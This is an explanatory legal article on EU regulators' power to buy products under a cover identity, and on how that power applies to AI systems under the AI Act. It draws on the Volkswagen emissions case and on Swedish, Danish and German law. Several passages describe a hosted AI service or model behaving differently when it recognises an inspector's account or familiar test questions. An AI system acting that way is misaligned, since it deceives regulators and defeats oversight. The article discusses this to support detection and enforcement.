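# Test purchases under a cover identity by EU market surveillance authorities, applied to AI systems

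## What is an undercover purchase, and why would an AI regulator want one?

In an undercover purchase, a public authority buys a product under a name, account or other details that hide its identity, to test what the seller supplies to ordinary customers. EU authorities that check toys, lifts and radio equipment can legally obtain products this way. The EU's AI Act extends the same product law, including this power, to artificial intelligence, although the power's scope there is open to dispute.

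Suppose an official opens a customer account with a chatbot, using a private e-mail address and an ordinary payment card. Over several days she enters prompts that her authority wrote beforehand. Some test whether the chatbot identifies itself as a machine, and others test whether it will produce an intimate image of a real person from a holiday photograph. She saves every prompt and response with the date and time. To the company, she looks like any other subscriber. If most people use the free version, she may not need the card, because a free account better shows what they receive.

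### How the EU checks products after sale

For many products, EU rules leave the first check to the maker. A toy manufacturer checks whether its toy meets the safety requirements, compiles the technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and starts selling. Some riskier goods need an independent testing body's assessment first, but governments generally don't approve each product before it goes on sale. Market surveillance comes afterwards, when national authorities check products on sale against the rules and act against those that fall short.

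The EU's general law on this work is *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the Market Surveillance Regulation. It covers products subject to a long list of EU laws, but not food or medicines, among other things. Each member state designates one or more authorities. They choose targets by risk, considering complaints, press reports and a firm's past record, then check documents and, where appropriate, test samples in a laboratory. They can demand technical information, inspect business premises unannounced and obtain samples. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, they can "acquire product samples without revealing their identity".

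An authority that finds a breach, for example through a test purchase, must require the firm to correct it within a set period. The firm may have to repair the product, warn its users, stop selling it or recall it from people who already have it. If the firm does nothing, the authority must ensure that the product is taken off the market or its sale is restricted, and it can impose penalties. The firm normally has at least ten working days to respond before any such order is made, and the order must state its exact grounds. Once an authority in one country has decided that a product breaks the rules, authorities elsewhere in the EU presume the same unless one of them investigates and concludes otherwise.

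The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. It bans some uses of AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems such as hiring tools, and has a separate chapter for the large models on which many applications run. For AI systems, it uses the enforcement system of product law. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes the powers of the national bodies, which can monitor remotely, see a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, take complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, demand corrections and impose penalties. Governments have chosen different kinds of bodies as national contact points, including Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer rights centre and Lithuania's communications regulator.

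In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and called the 2026 amendment from here on, changed the Act. It took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Much of the amendment simplifies duties for companies, and it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also gives a larger role to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission whose main task had been to supervise large models. The AI Office is now in charge of many chatbots as well, chiefly those whose maker also developed the underlying model. It has the same powers over them that national authorities have under the Market Surveillance Regulation, including the power to buy under a cover identity.

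### What the customer gets when the product is AI

The AI Act distinguishes an AI system from a general-purpose AI model. A system is an application that people can use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained component underneath, which can perform many different tasks. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models that produce its answers are models. Other companies can build thousands of systems on one model. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, lists systems and models separately and covers companies outside the EU that place either on the EU market.

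A provider develops a system or a model and places it on the market, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and an employer that uses the program is the deployer. A company can be both, for instance when it builds a chatbot and its own staff use it to answer customers.

AI reaches customers in three main ways, and a tester ends up holding something different in each case:

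- Through an app or website. A person opens ChatGPT in a browser and types. The software runs on the provider's computers, and the user sees only the replies.
- Through an API, or application programming interface, a connection over which a customer's own software sends requests to a model that the provider runs. A travel company might connect its booking assistant to one of OpenAI's models like this. The traveller sees the travel company's product and may never learn whose model wrote the answer.
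- As downloadable weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. The French company Mistral AI published the weights of its Mistral 7B model in 2023, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

Downloaded model weights come closest to a toy bought in a shop. The official has a copy, the maker cannot alter it afterwards, and a second laboratory can repeat the test on the same file. With an app or an API, the official keeps only a record of what the service returned on a particular day. By the following week, the provider may have replaced the model or changed its filters for reasons unrelated to any inspection. Product authorities already faced a milder form of this problem with goods sold online. A recital (an introductory explanatory paragraph) of the Market Surveillance Regulation lists the lack of physical access to products among the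 difficulties of checking such goods.

### Why hide the buyer?

A seller who knows that the customer is an inspector can supply a better item than ordinary buyers get. A shopkeeper can avoid selling the inspector a doubtful charger, and a manufacturer required to send in a sample can pick one it has already tested. The result also misleads if an honest firm puts its best engineer on the regulator's order.

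The provider of a hosted AI service can easily give an inspector special treatment, because there is no physical item to swap. It could apply stricter filters to one account, or direct that account's requests to a more careful version of the model, and the official would see no sign of this on screen. Whether providers can identify auditors in practice is a technical question, but the possibility is enough to make a test from a known government account hard to interpret. With disclosed access, where the provider knows that the authority is looking, officials can examine documents and source code that customers never see, but they cannot establish from that access alone that the service they are shown is the one the public gets.

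### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that behaved well during inspection and badly in ordinary use. American regulators certify cars with a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that the company installed software that detected this test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the clues the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car on rollers covers a long distance without anyone turning the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road.

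Measurements on real roads revealed the discrepancy. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported tests of three diesel cars by a West Virginia University team under contract to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on Californian highways, in city traffic and up and down hills, though not every car covered every route. Two of the cars also went through the standard test at the California regulator's laboratory. The figures below are in grams of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

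| Car | Laboratory test | Route averages on the road | Multiple of the limit on the road, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 0.61 to 1.51 | 15 to 35 |
| B | 0.016 | 0.34 to 0.82 | 5 to 20 |
| C | no result | 0.05 to 0.41 | around 1 or below; about 10 on the hill route |

Cars A and B passed comfortably in the laboratory and failed on every road route. The team had checked the obvious innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. When the researchers ran car B on the rollers with both sets of equipment attached, the portable instruments measured 0.015 grams per kilometre and the laboratory's measured 0.018, a gap far too small to explain the road failures. The laboratory test also includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions, while the road runs started with warm engines, which if anything should have made the road results lower.

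Even so, Thompson and colleagues accused nobody. They did not name the makes, they confined their conclusions to the three vehicles, and they suggested engineering reasons for car B's results, such as a catalyst that was too small. The university later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The road tests gave regulators a gap that the manufacturer had to explain. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the EPA and the California regulator demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

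The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, and a week later it announced that its checks would include screening for such "defeat devices". The case eventually covered about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Since the affected cars went back to model year 2009, the software had gone undetected in official tests for years before anyone compared the test results with emissions on the road.

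The parallel with undercover purchases is imperfect. The case arose under American law, and the EU has separate surveillance rules for cars. More importantly, the software reacted to the test and had no information about who owned the car. An official who bought a Volkswagen under a false name and tested it on rollers would still have recorded a clean result. The West Virginia team found the problem because it drove the cars roughly as their owners do.

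An AI regulator would have to prevent both its account and its questions from revealing a test. A hosted service, unlike a car that has left the factory, can treat one customer differently from the next, so the account must not point to an authority. A cover identity addresses that problem but does not disguise the questions, and a model or a filter could respond differently to familiar test questions whoever sends them.

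How useful the power is for AI therefore depends on questions that the law, written largely for manufactured goods, does not obviously settle. One is whether a conversation with a hosted chatbot, or a batch of replies from an API, counts as a product sample, and which authority may collect it. Others are which breaches the sample could reveal, whether the provider could recognise the tester, and whether the record would stand up when the company contests it.

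## What does Article 14(4)(j) allow?

Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation lists the minimum powers that each EU country must give the authorities that check products. Article 14(4)(j) is the legal basis for undercover purchases. It covers the power "to acquire product samples, including under a cover identity", and to inspect and reverse-engineer those samples. The EU's consolidated text shows no change to the clause since 2019.

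### From the shop to the laboratory

"Acquire" covers more than buying. An official with doubts about a phone charger can buy one in a shop, order one online or accept one that a seller is giving away. The free charger is included because the regulation treats free supply in the course of business as making a product available on the market. Point (j) does not require sellers to provide units for free, and it does not specify how many units an authority may acquire. Article 11(3) provides for laboratory checks based on "adequate samples". The authority will want several chargers if testing destroys them or if a single failure could be due to a defect in that one unit.

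The regulation defines 26 terms, but it does not define "sample", or "product" on its own. This causes no difficulty for a toy, because the sample is a unit of the model on sale, and if its design lets a small wheel come off, the other units will have the same fault. The word "sample" is harder to apply to software that stays on the seller's own computers.

The Regulation does not define "cover identity" either. For a toy ordered online, a private-looking name, an ordinary e-mail address and a delivery address other than the authority's office are enough. More elaborate deceptions are harder to justify from the text. Point (j) does not mention forged documents, front companies or false statements to a bank, and Article 14(2) requires authorities to use their powers in accordance with EU and national law. If a wholesaler sells chargers only to registered traders, national law determines whether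 an official may pose as one.

Grammatically, the cover identity applies to acquiring the product. Inspectors don't need a cover to examine a toy in a laboratory, because the manufacturer can't see what they do with it. But a seller that keeps running the product during the test could observe the test, and the clause does not expressly extend the cover to that stage.

The official first inspects what anyone can see, such as the warnings on the toy's box, the responsible firm's name and postal address, and the CE mark, by which the maker declares that the toy meets EU rules. The official may also send the paint for chemical analysis or run the charger at full load to see how hot it gets. Point (j) does not contain the word "test", but Article 11(3) provides for laboratory checks on samples. A seller may answer a failed test with a certificate from an accredited testing body, and the authority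 must take due account of it under Article 11(5). But the certificate describes the unit that the testing body received, and if the anonymously bought unit differs from that one, the difference is worth investigating.

Reverse-engineering means examining a finished product to work out how its maker built it. A technician would open the charger, measure the gap between the mains-voltage and low-voltage parts, trace the circuit and perhaps read the code on its chip. She can do this without the manufacturer's help or knowledge. Under point (a) of the same paragraph, an authority can instead require a firm to give access to embedded software, but only as far as it needs that access to assess compliance, and the firm then knows about the investigation. In both cases, Article 17 obliges the authority to respect commercial secrecy, so discovering a design does not entitle it to publish that design.

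The closing words of point (j) limit the power to identifying non-compliance and obtaining evidence, so an authority may not use it to study a foreign firm's charger to benefit a domestic competitor. Non-compliance means failure to meet any requirement of the product laws that the regulation covers, so a missing postal address counts as well as a flammable doll. An official may also buy a product to find out whether there is a breach, without a complaint or prior proof. She should still be able to explain why she picked that product, because Article 11(3) requires authorities to choose their checks by risk.

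### Is the cover identity a last resort?

Under recital 40 in the regulation's preamble, authorities should have the power to purchase products under a cover identity "where the evidence cannot be obtained by other means", but Article 14(4)(j) does not include this condition. An official who orders a toy under a private name when she could have asked the manufacturer for one therefore complies with the article, though she may be disregarding the recital.

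EU institutions must give reasons for the laws they adopt, which they do in the recitals of the preamble. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998) it held that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from an act's provisions. So recital 40 cannot by itself make an undercover purchase unlawful, but it can influence how a court interprets Article 14(4)(j) if the article's wording allows more than one reading.

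Those who regard the cover identity as an ordinary tool can cite the next item on the list, point (k). It lets authorities have content removed from a website, or access to the site restricted, but only "where no other effective means are available to eliminate a serious risk". Recital 41 contains a similar condition for those measures, and the recital next to it does the same for the cover identity. The legislators carried the condition into the binding text only for the website measures, which is hard to explain as an oversight. The word "including" in point (j) also presents the cover identity as one way of acquiring a sample, on a par with an open purchase.

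A company that objects to a test could reply that the article does not mention the condition in recital 40 but does not contradict it either, so reading the condition into point (j) would explain the provision without departing from it. Article 14(2) makes every power in the list subject to proportionality, and under general EU law a proportionate measure must use the least intrusive means suitable for achieving its aim. Deceiving a trader is more intrusive than asking, so on this view recital 40 merely spells out what proportionality requires when an official conceals her identity. Recital 42 also supports the company, since under it authorities should choose the measures that are "essential to address the infringement".

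The text favours the ordinary-tool reading, mainly because of the contrast with point (k). But the two readings often lead to the same result, because both depend largely on what counts as "the evidence". Suppose the official wants to know whether a charger sold online matches the one described in the manufacturer's file. The seller chooses which unit to ship, so the evidence she needs is the unit an unsuspecting customer would receive. She cannot get that unit openly, so she meets the recital's condition.

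A false name adds nothing when an official buys a charger off a shop's rack, because she could show her badge, take a box and test it without giving the shopkeeper a chance to swap it. A strict reading of the recital would therefore rule out the cover identity. Proportionality alone would probably allow it, since an anonymous purchase does the shopkeeper hardly any harm. The two readings also give different results when an authority uses a cover identity for convenience, for instance to obtain a manual that the manufacturer would have had to supply on request.

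Recital 40 refers to purchases, whereas the article covers every kind of acquisition. That difference is a weak basis for arguing that the recital's condition does not apply to free samples, because the reason for restraint is the deception, which is the same whether or not the authority pays.

Under either reading, an authority can protect itself by explaining in a short note, before the purchase, what it wants to learn and why an open request would not reveal it. The regulation does not require such a note, but one would take minutes to write and would be much more convincing than an explanation written after the company has complained.

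### Proportionality, permission and cost

Article 14(2) requires the use of each power to be proportionate to the purpose of the measure and to the harm that the breach has caused or could cause. An authority could easily defend ordering one doll under an invented name to check for a banned chemical, but would find it much harder to defend posing as a wholesaler for months over a misprinted label. The same paragraph requires authorities to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, procedural safeguards and data protection law. Data protection law applies even to small purchases, because a trader on an online marketplace may be a private individual whose name and home address end up in the authority's file. Article 14(2) also refers to national principles on freedom of expression and the media, which hardly matter for a charger but could matter for a product that generates text.

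Article 14(3) lets member states allow their authorities to use their powers directly, go through another public body, or apply to a court for approval. The words "as appropriate" seem to leave room for different arrangements for different powers. A country could let its officials demand documents without a court's approval but require that approval before they buy anything under a false name. The same undercover purchase might therefore need a judge's approval in one country but not in another. Recital 42 also leaves countries free to set further conditions and limits, so a national parliament could make the last-resort condition of recital 40 binding in its own law.

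The rules on evidence are looser, because Article 14(5) lets authorities use any document, finding, statement or intelligence in their investigations, whatever its format. For the charger, that covers the laboratory report, a saved copy of the web page that advertised it, and the chat in which the seller claimed it was safe to leave plugged in overnight. Article 14(5) does not oblige a court to believe this material, and it does not remove the company's right to answer it.

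Under Article 11(6), an authority in one member state may use evidence from another "without any further formal requirements". If Dutch officials buy and test a toy, Spanish officials can rely on the test report without repeating the test or having the papers certified. The provision does not require them to rely on it, so they may still run their own test.

Countries can set their own conditions for undercover purchases, and the regulation does not settle whether an authority may use evidence from a purchase abroad that did not meet its own country's conditions. Suppose country A requires a judge's approval for undercover purchases and country B does not. Officials in B buy a charger without court approval and send the results to A. Article 11(6) appears to let A use them. A company in A could object, citing the safeguards in Article 14(2), that the authority obtained through another country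 what it could not lawfully have obtained itself. The authority would have the stronger argument if B bought the charger for its own investigation, but a much weaker case if A had asked for the purchase to avoid its own judge.

Under Article 15, member states may authorise their authorities to recover from a firm "the totality of the costs" of their work on its non-compliance, expressly including testing and storage. This would seem to cover the price of the sample, though the article does not mention it. If the product complies, or if national law does not provide for recovery, the taxpayer pays for both the sample and the testing. An authority that buys widely to learn how a market behaves will therefore bear most of the cost itself, at least when most of the products comply.

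### If a country has not conferred the power

Article 14(1) requires member states to confer powers on their market surveillance authorities, and point (j) is in the list of powers they must confer "at least". An EU regulation normally applies in every member state without national legislation, but here a national rule must also give the power to a particular body.

If the national rule is missing, an authority might try to rely on the regulation directly, arguing that point (j) is clear enough to apply as it stands. But Article 14(3) leaves the national legislature to decide whether the authority may act alone, must go through another body or must apply to a court. Until it decides, nobody can tell whether the official who placed the order was entitled to do so. A company accused on evidence from her purchase would have a serious argument that she had no legal basis for concealing her identity.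 Its objection would be weaker if she had walked into a shop and paid cash without giving a name, since ordinary customers do that every day.

The country would be in breach of EU law, and the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice. That takes years and would not help an investigation already under way. In the meantime, the authority can use its other powers, such as demanding documents or buying the product openly.

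Under Article 22, an authority that cannot finish an investigation because it cannot access certain information may also send a reasoned request to its counterpart in a member state where access can be enforced. The counterpart must supply the relevant information within 30 days and must investigate where appropriate to gather it. It may refuse if the request does not show why the information is necessary, or if the work would substantially impair its own activities. These rules seem to have been written for documents held by a firm in another country. It is debatable whether they also cover a request to make an undercover purchase that the first authority has no power to make.

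### Where the clause came from

Before 2019, a 2008 regulation governed market surveillance. It let authorities enter business premises and take samples but did not mention cover identities. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2017. A European Parliament committee voted on the text in September 2018, Parliament and Council negotiators reached agreement on 7 February 2019, and the Council adopted it on 14 June, according to *Updates on selected EU legislation* (2026), a list kept by AREA, the European association of refrigeration and air-conditioning contractors. National authorities have applied the new regulation since July 2021.

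The recitals explain the longer list of powers. Authorities' powers and resources differed between countries, and a firm could move to wherever enforcement was weakest. Recital 34 therefore calls for a common set of powers, strong enough to deal with online trade and with firms that "willingly infringe" the rules.

Point (j) may have been modelled on the EU's regulation on cooperation between consumer protection authorities, which was adopted in the same month as the Commission's 2017 proposal. That regulation lets those authorities buy goods or services as test purchases, "where necessary, under a cover identity". The similar wording does not prove that the drafters copied it. Point (j) lacks the necessity condition found in the consumer regulation's binding text, which gives some further support to the ordinary-tool reading. Point (j) is also narrower, because it covers only product samples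 and does not mention services.

### The planned European Product Act

The Market Surveillance Regulation is under revision. Recital 63 called for an evaluation that would take account of new technology and prepare for changes, particularly to the regulation's scope. A follow-up document from the European Parliament (2026) describes the evaluation and revision as part of a single package, with a proposal expected in the third quarter of 2026. The package would produce a European Product Act, which the Council of the EU (2026) expected to merge the regulation with the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU product laws. Rules on technical standards would be revised separately. According to EPRS (2026), the Parliament's research service, the main reasons are the age of some of the legislation and the flow of unsafe goods ordered online from outside the EU.

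Few of those affected defend the present system. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, says market surveillance is "still not working as it should", and the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants stronger enforcement at EU level. A draft of the EU Product Act leaked in September 2026 would partly address both concerns. *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) described a fee on products entering the EU and new digital tools for customs officers, and gave 6 October as the planned release date. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) also reported liability for online marketplaces and centralised enforcement. The German e-commerce association bevh, in its press statement *European Product Act*, welcomed a provision that would let the Commission itself investigate suppliers from outside the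 EU and enforce the law against them. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission has made its proposal on standards.

The changes these accounts highlight concern imports, marketplaces and fees, not cover identities or software. Even so, the revision could settle some of the doubts about point (j). Legislators could move the condition in recital 40 into the article, which would make the cover identity a last resort in law, or delete it from the preamble. They could also define "product" to clearly include or exclude software. Because the AI Act takes its enforcement powers from the Market Surveillance Regulation by reference, any of these changes would normally apply to AI systems too.

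If the Commission gains its own investigative powers, it may also want to make test purchases itself. It has already asked for that power in consumer law. The National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package* describes a proposal that would let the Commission make test purchases when it investigates large companies for breaches that affect consumers across most of the EU, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

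None of this will change the law soon. The Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text, and the 2019 regulation took about three and a half years to go from the Commission's proposal to full application. At the same pace, a proposal made in October 2026 would apply in full in the spring of 2030. Until a new law replaces it, the 2019 wording of point (j) applies.

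## How have authorities used the power, and what do national laws require?

Officials in some countries were buying goods under cover names long before point (j) began to apply in July 2021. Scottish council officers tested web shops this way in 2012 and 2013, when the United Kingdom was still in the EU. Official guides describe the procedure for ordinary goods in some detail, but results are harder to find. The most detailed British figures concern refunds rather than dangerous products.

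### The steps of an undercover purchase

An official who suspects that a cheap travel adapter sold online can give its user an electric shock would usually take a sample in the way set out in NMSO's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025). An Irish market surveillance office publishes the guide, but experts from authorities across the EU wrote it. *Good Practice in Market Surveillance Activities related to Non-Food Consumer Products* (Snijders, van der Graaf and Coyne, 2014), a study for the European Commission, describes how British officials handled their cover identities.

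The official first has to decide whether to check this adapter. She considers the seller's record, any complaints and how many people buy the adapter. If she knows little, for instance because the seller is new, the guide allows her to pick products at random. She also looks the adapter up in ICSMS, the database in which EU authorities record their product checks, because colleagues in another country may already have tested it.

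The number of adapters she orders depends on what she wants to establish. If the suspected fault lies in the design, such as a missing safety device, one model is enough. If her authority wants to publish the share of unsafe adapters on the whole market, it must know roughly how many models there are and select a representative sample. The guide recommends agreeing on the number with the laboratory beforehand. Some national laws also call for a sealed spare for independent testing if someone disputes the result. It is safer for her to order the spare at the same time, since an adapter bought a month later may come from a different batch.

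An officer making a test purchase needs a cover identity. British officers normally worked in council offices on council computers, but for a test purchase they could not use their official identity, e-mail address or credit card, and they had to have the parcel delivered somewhere other than the office. Snijders and colleagues reported that some authorities found this hard to arrange, partly because of their internal procedures and tight budgets. A finance department that pays suppliers against official purchase orders may have no procedure for issuing a card that does not name the council.

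Authorities do not always pay for samples, because national law determines whether they must. If they pay, the seller must issue a receipt. If they don't, the sample remains the seller's property and the authority gives the seller an official proof of sampling. An undercover buyer cannot do this without revealing that she works for the authority, so online she will normally pay like any other customer. The receipt then shows the cover name, and the authority's file must link that name to the official who placed the order.

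The guide's standard sampling document poses a similar problem because both the inspector and a representative of the firm sign it, and a seller who thinks the inspector is a private customer cannot do so. The document records the label details, the number of items, the place and date, and photographs. In a covert purchase, the authority would instead have to rely on saved copies of the product page and checkout, the order confirmation, the payment record and photographs of the unopened parcel.

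Those records matter most in drop-shipping, where the web shop holds no stock and a supplier, often outside the EU, sends the goods to the customer. According to the European Commission's *Online market surveillance*, the final report of a joint project in 2021, such shops may use generic product photographs and deny responsibility by claiming to be only intermediaries. A test purchase at least shows what the customer receives, and the label on the parcel may identify the sender.

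From then on, the authority treats an undercover sample like any other. It stores the sample so that nobody can tamper with it, labels it, and records each person who handles it until the test. If national law requires seals, the laboratory removes them only when testing begins and records that it did. The laboratory then applies the tests for that kind of product. For the European Commission's *Toys from non-EU webshops*, another joint project from 2021, the test plan combined parts of two European toy standards, one on mechanical and physical properties and the other on the release of certain chemical elements.

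After a failed test, the authority enters the product in ICSMS, if it has not already done so, identifies the manufacturer or importer, and asks for the declaration of conformity and, if necessary, the technical file. Under the guide, authorities should also talk to the firms concerned before making a final decision. The guide requires the authority to prove that the adapters it bought break the rules. It requires the firm to prove that the fault is confined to those adapters, so a small purchase can lead to a case about thousands of units.

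By the time the authority requests the file, the firm knows about the investigation but may not know about the anonymous order. National law determines whether the authority must reveal the order.

### The Scottish web shop exercise

In the United Kingdom, 202 local Trading Standards offices were responsible for product safety and much of consumer protection. Twenty-two of the Scottish offices joined the 2012–13 exercise, which their professional association organised. They chose 220 websites selling consumer goods, run by businesses of all sizes, and avoided likely scams, so the findings concern broadly reputable traders.

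The officers first did a "web sweep", reading the sites to check them against the main rules for online selling. They then bought goods from some of the sites where the sweep had suggested a problem. The sweep had raised particular doubts about customers' right to cancel, so the officers also cancelled purchases to see whether they would get a refund.

Snijders and colleagues reported these results from the purchasing stage:

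- 7 in 10 sites needed some action from Trading Standards officers.
- 43% did not tell customers about their right to cancel.
- More than 1 in 4 unlawfully kept the original delivery charge when they made a refund.
- 1 in 5 added unexpected surcharges late in the buying process.

The study gives inconsistent figures for how many test transactions did not lead to a full refund, with 2 in 5 in one passage and over 50% in another. The two figures may be shares of different totals, but the study does not explain the difference or give the number of purchases.

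These percentages probably overstate non-compliance across all web shops, because the officers bought from sites that already looked doubtful. The study put the overall rate at around 20 to 40% for this exercise and similar ones in Scotland. That was still much higher than officers typically saw in physical shops.

The purchases were useful mainly for revealing what officers could not have learned from reading the website. An officer can see that a page does not mention the right to cancel, but to learn whether the shop keeps the delivery charge after a cancellation, she has to buy something and cancel the order. The same goes for any promise that a seller can keep or break only after the sale.

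The Scottish figures are good evidence that a cover purchase can reveal how a trader treats customers, but hardly any evidence of how well it detects faulty products. The officers followed up any safety problems they came across, but Snijders and colleagues had no information on how many non-compliant or dangerous products British test purchases had uncovered.

In Britain, the general rules on distance selling gave officers no direct power to make test purchases, but the Localism Act 2011 let councils make them to check compliance with most consumer protection laws. According to the study, British practice did not treat a test purchase as entrapment, which is when an official induces someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. But officers needed a complaint or other intelligence before they could make a test purchase, which is stricter than point (j).

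The authorities could also do little about a seller based elsewhere, even in another EU country. Snijders and colleagues found that European authorities had few legal means of making a trader outside the EU even respond. An authority can order anonymously from a foreign web shop as easily as from a domestic one, but it may have nobody to hold responsible if the product fails.

### What authorities reported after 2021

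The European Commission funds joint projects called CASP (Coordinated Activities on the Safety of Products), in which national authorities test goods together and compare methods. The 2020 round produced good practices for mystery shopping, the projects' term for undercover purchases. In the 2021 round, 20 authorities from 13 countries worked on online market surveillance. Polls at the first meeting found that most of them checked online sales only occasionally, and the Commission added that they often only inspected web shops by hand. This suggests that they rarely made undercover purchases online.

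One aim of the 2022 round was to help authorities better understand and use mystery shopping and website takedowns under the Market Surveillance Regulation. Twelve authorities from nine countries took part, according to the European Commission's *Marknadsövervakning på nätet*, the Swedish edition of the final report. Three were Belgian, two were Czech, and one each came from Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Norway, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. Norway is not an EU member but belongs to the European Economic Area, which applies much of the same product law.

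Before the first meeting, the participants answered a survey about what they already knew, how they checked online sales and what difficulties they faced. A small group then focused on the new powers. Authorities posted accounts of their experience with mystery shopping on a shared website and discussed them at a workshop. The group used this material to write a guidance document on first experiences, current difficulties and good practice, and the project passed its guidance on to the authorities.

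Little of it reached the published final report. That report does not give the number of participants that had bought anything under a cover identity, and it does not name the obstacles they met in doing so. Its recommendations to authorities cover other things:

- using website takedowns effectively, within the limits of point (k)
- using free software to search web shops
- keeping up with blockchain technology, which some companies use to trace goods
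- spreading the tools that the CASP projects had developed

None of them mentions mystery shopping. The project therefore shows that authorities wanted to learn from one another about a power that was new to many of them, but not how often they used it, if at all. Twelve authorities that chose to join are also weak evidence about the rest.

The 2021 report gives more detail on the general difficulties of online work. Authorities could not always find out who ran a web shop, sellers outside the EU often did not answer, and those sellers might not comply even when an authority reached them. An undercover purchase can help identify who runs a shop, because a parcel and a payment leave traces, but it does not make sellers outside the EU answer or comply.

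In 2014 Snijders and colleagues noted that several EU countries did not use mystery shopping, that some of them had difficulty with the legal basis, and that private firms doing similar work for companies had damaged its reputation. Point (j) was meant to resolve the legal basis, but that still depends on national law. According to NMSO's guide, the Commission is preparing guidance on e-commerce investigations.

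### National laws compared

Sweden has written the last-resort idea into binding law. *SFS 2021:682* (2021), in Svensk författningssamling (SFS), the official collection of statutes, amended the act on energy labels. The authority that the government designates may acquire, inspect and dismantle samples. It may use a hidden identity to do so only if that is necessary to achieve the purpose of the check, and it must inform the firm afterwards. *SFS 2022:1111* (2022) and *Section 16 of The Swedish Work Environment Act* set the same two conditions.

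The wording of the Swedish acts is close to that of recital 40, but the test is different. Under the recital, the test is whether the authority could obtain the evidence in another way, while under the Swedish acts it is whether the check would succeed without the hidden identity. The two tests would give the same result in most cases.

*SFS 2021:677* (2021), in Svensk författningssamling, requires the authority to tell the firm about the purchase as soon as it can do so without defeating the purpose of the measure. The EU regulation's text on samples contains no such duty. The authority could presumably wait while a second order from the same seller was on its way. Once the laboratory has finished and the authority plans no more purchases, further delay would be hard to justify. The notice gives the firm a chance to object, which it could not do before it knew about the purchase.

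These clauses do not require a court's permission for a cover identity, so the authority itself first judges whether one is necessary. *SFS 2021:677* allows appeals to an administrative court against several kinds of decision by the authority. The clauses also do not mention payment cards, invented names or false documents. The words "hidden identity" seem to allow an invented name on an order form, but the Swedish text gives an official little basis for using a forged identity card.

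*SFS 2021:677* also refers to the EU regulation "in its original wording". If the EU amends point (j), the reference will still be to the old text, and the Swedish parliament may have to update the act. Any change in the planned European Product Act could therefore reach Swedish officials later than the EU timetable suggests.

Denmark legislated a year before the EU regulation applied in full. According to the law firm Njord Law, an act of June 2020 on products and market surveillance gave the Danish Safety Technology Authority a legal basis for checks under a "hidden identity" from 1 July that year. The firm described this as a new tool in practice. The act also extended the authority's other enforcement powers and made penalties harsher.

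Germany's reform aimed instead to align surveillance rules across products. The EU regulation covers products for which the EU has common rules, while a separate German act governed the surveillance of many others. A bill before the Bundestag, the German parliament, described having two sets of rules as unsatisfactory for companies and officials, and extended the main provisions of the EU regulation to the remaining products where appropriate. According to a later Bundestag paper, German authorities can therefore acquire samples of both kinds of product to check them, and can order platforms to restrict access to web pages when a product poses a serious risk.

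A power to acquire samples does not necessarily include permission to hide who is acquiring them. In Sweden, inspectors of food supplements and other foods had no legal basis for acting without identifying themselves until a new law took effect, the regional newspaper Skaraborgs Nyheter reported. They may now buy food under a hidden identity when necessary and tell the company afterwards. The inspectors needed a statute to buy food anonymously, even though any customer could already do so. That strengthens the objection to covert purchases in a country that has not conferred the power in point (j).

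These examples differ more in their conditions than in their basic idea. An authority planning the same purchase in several countries would be safest if it met the strictest set of conditions in every country.

### From goods to AI

AI authorities also need a national rule, and Sweden's approach suggests how they could be left without one. Sweden put the cover-identity rule in separate acts for separate subjects, so an official who may covertly buy a refrigerator to check its energy label would need another provision to covertly buy and check a hiring tool. According to Njord Law, Denmark gave the power to a named authority, and an AI regulator elsewhere in government could not automatically use it.

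A national law implementing the AI Act should therefore name the responsible body and specify its powers. The clearest way would be to refer to Article 14(4)(j) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, or to the whole list of powers in that article, and add any conditions the country wants.

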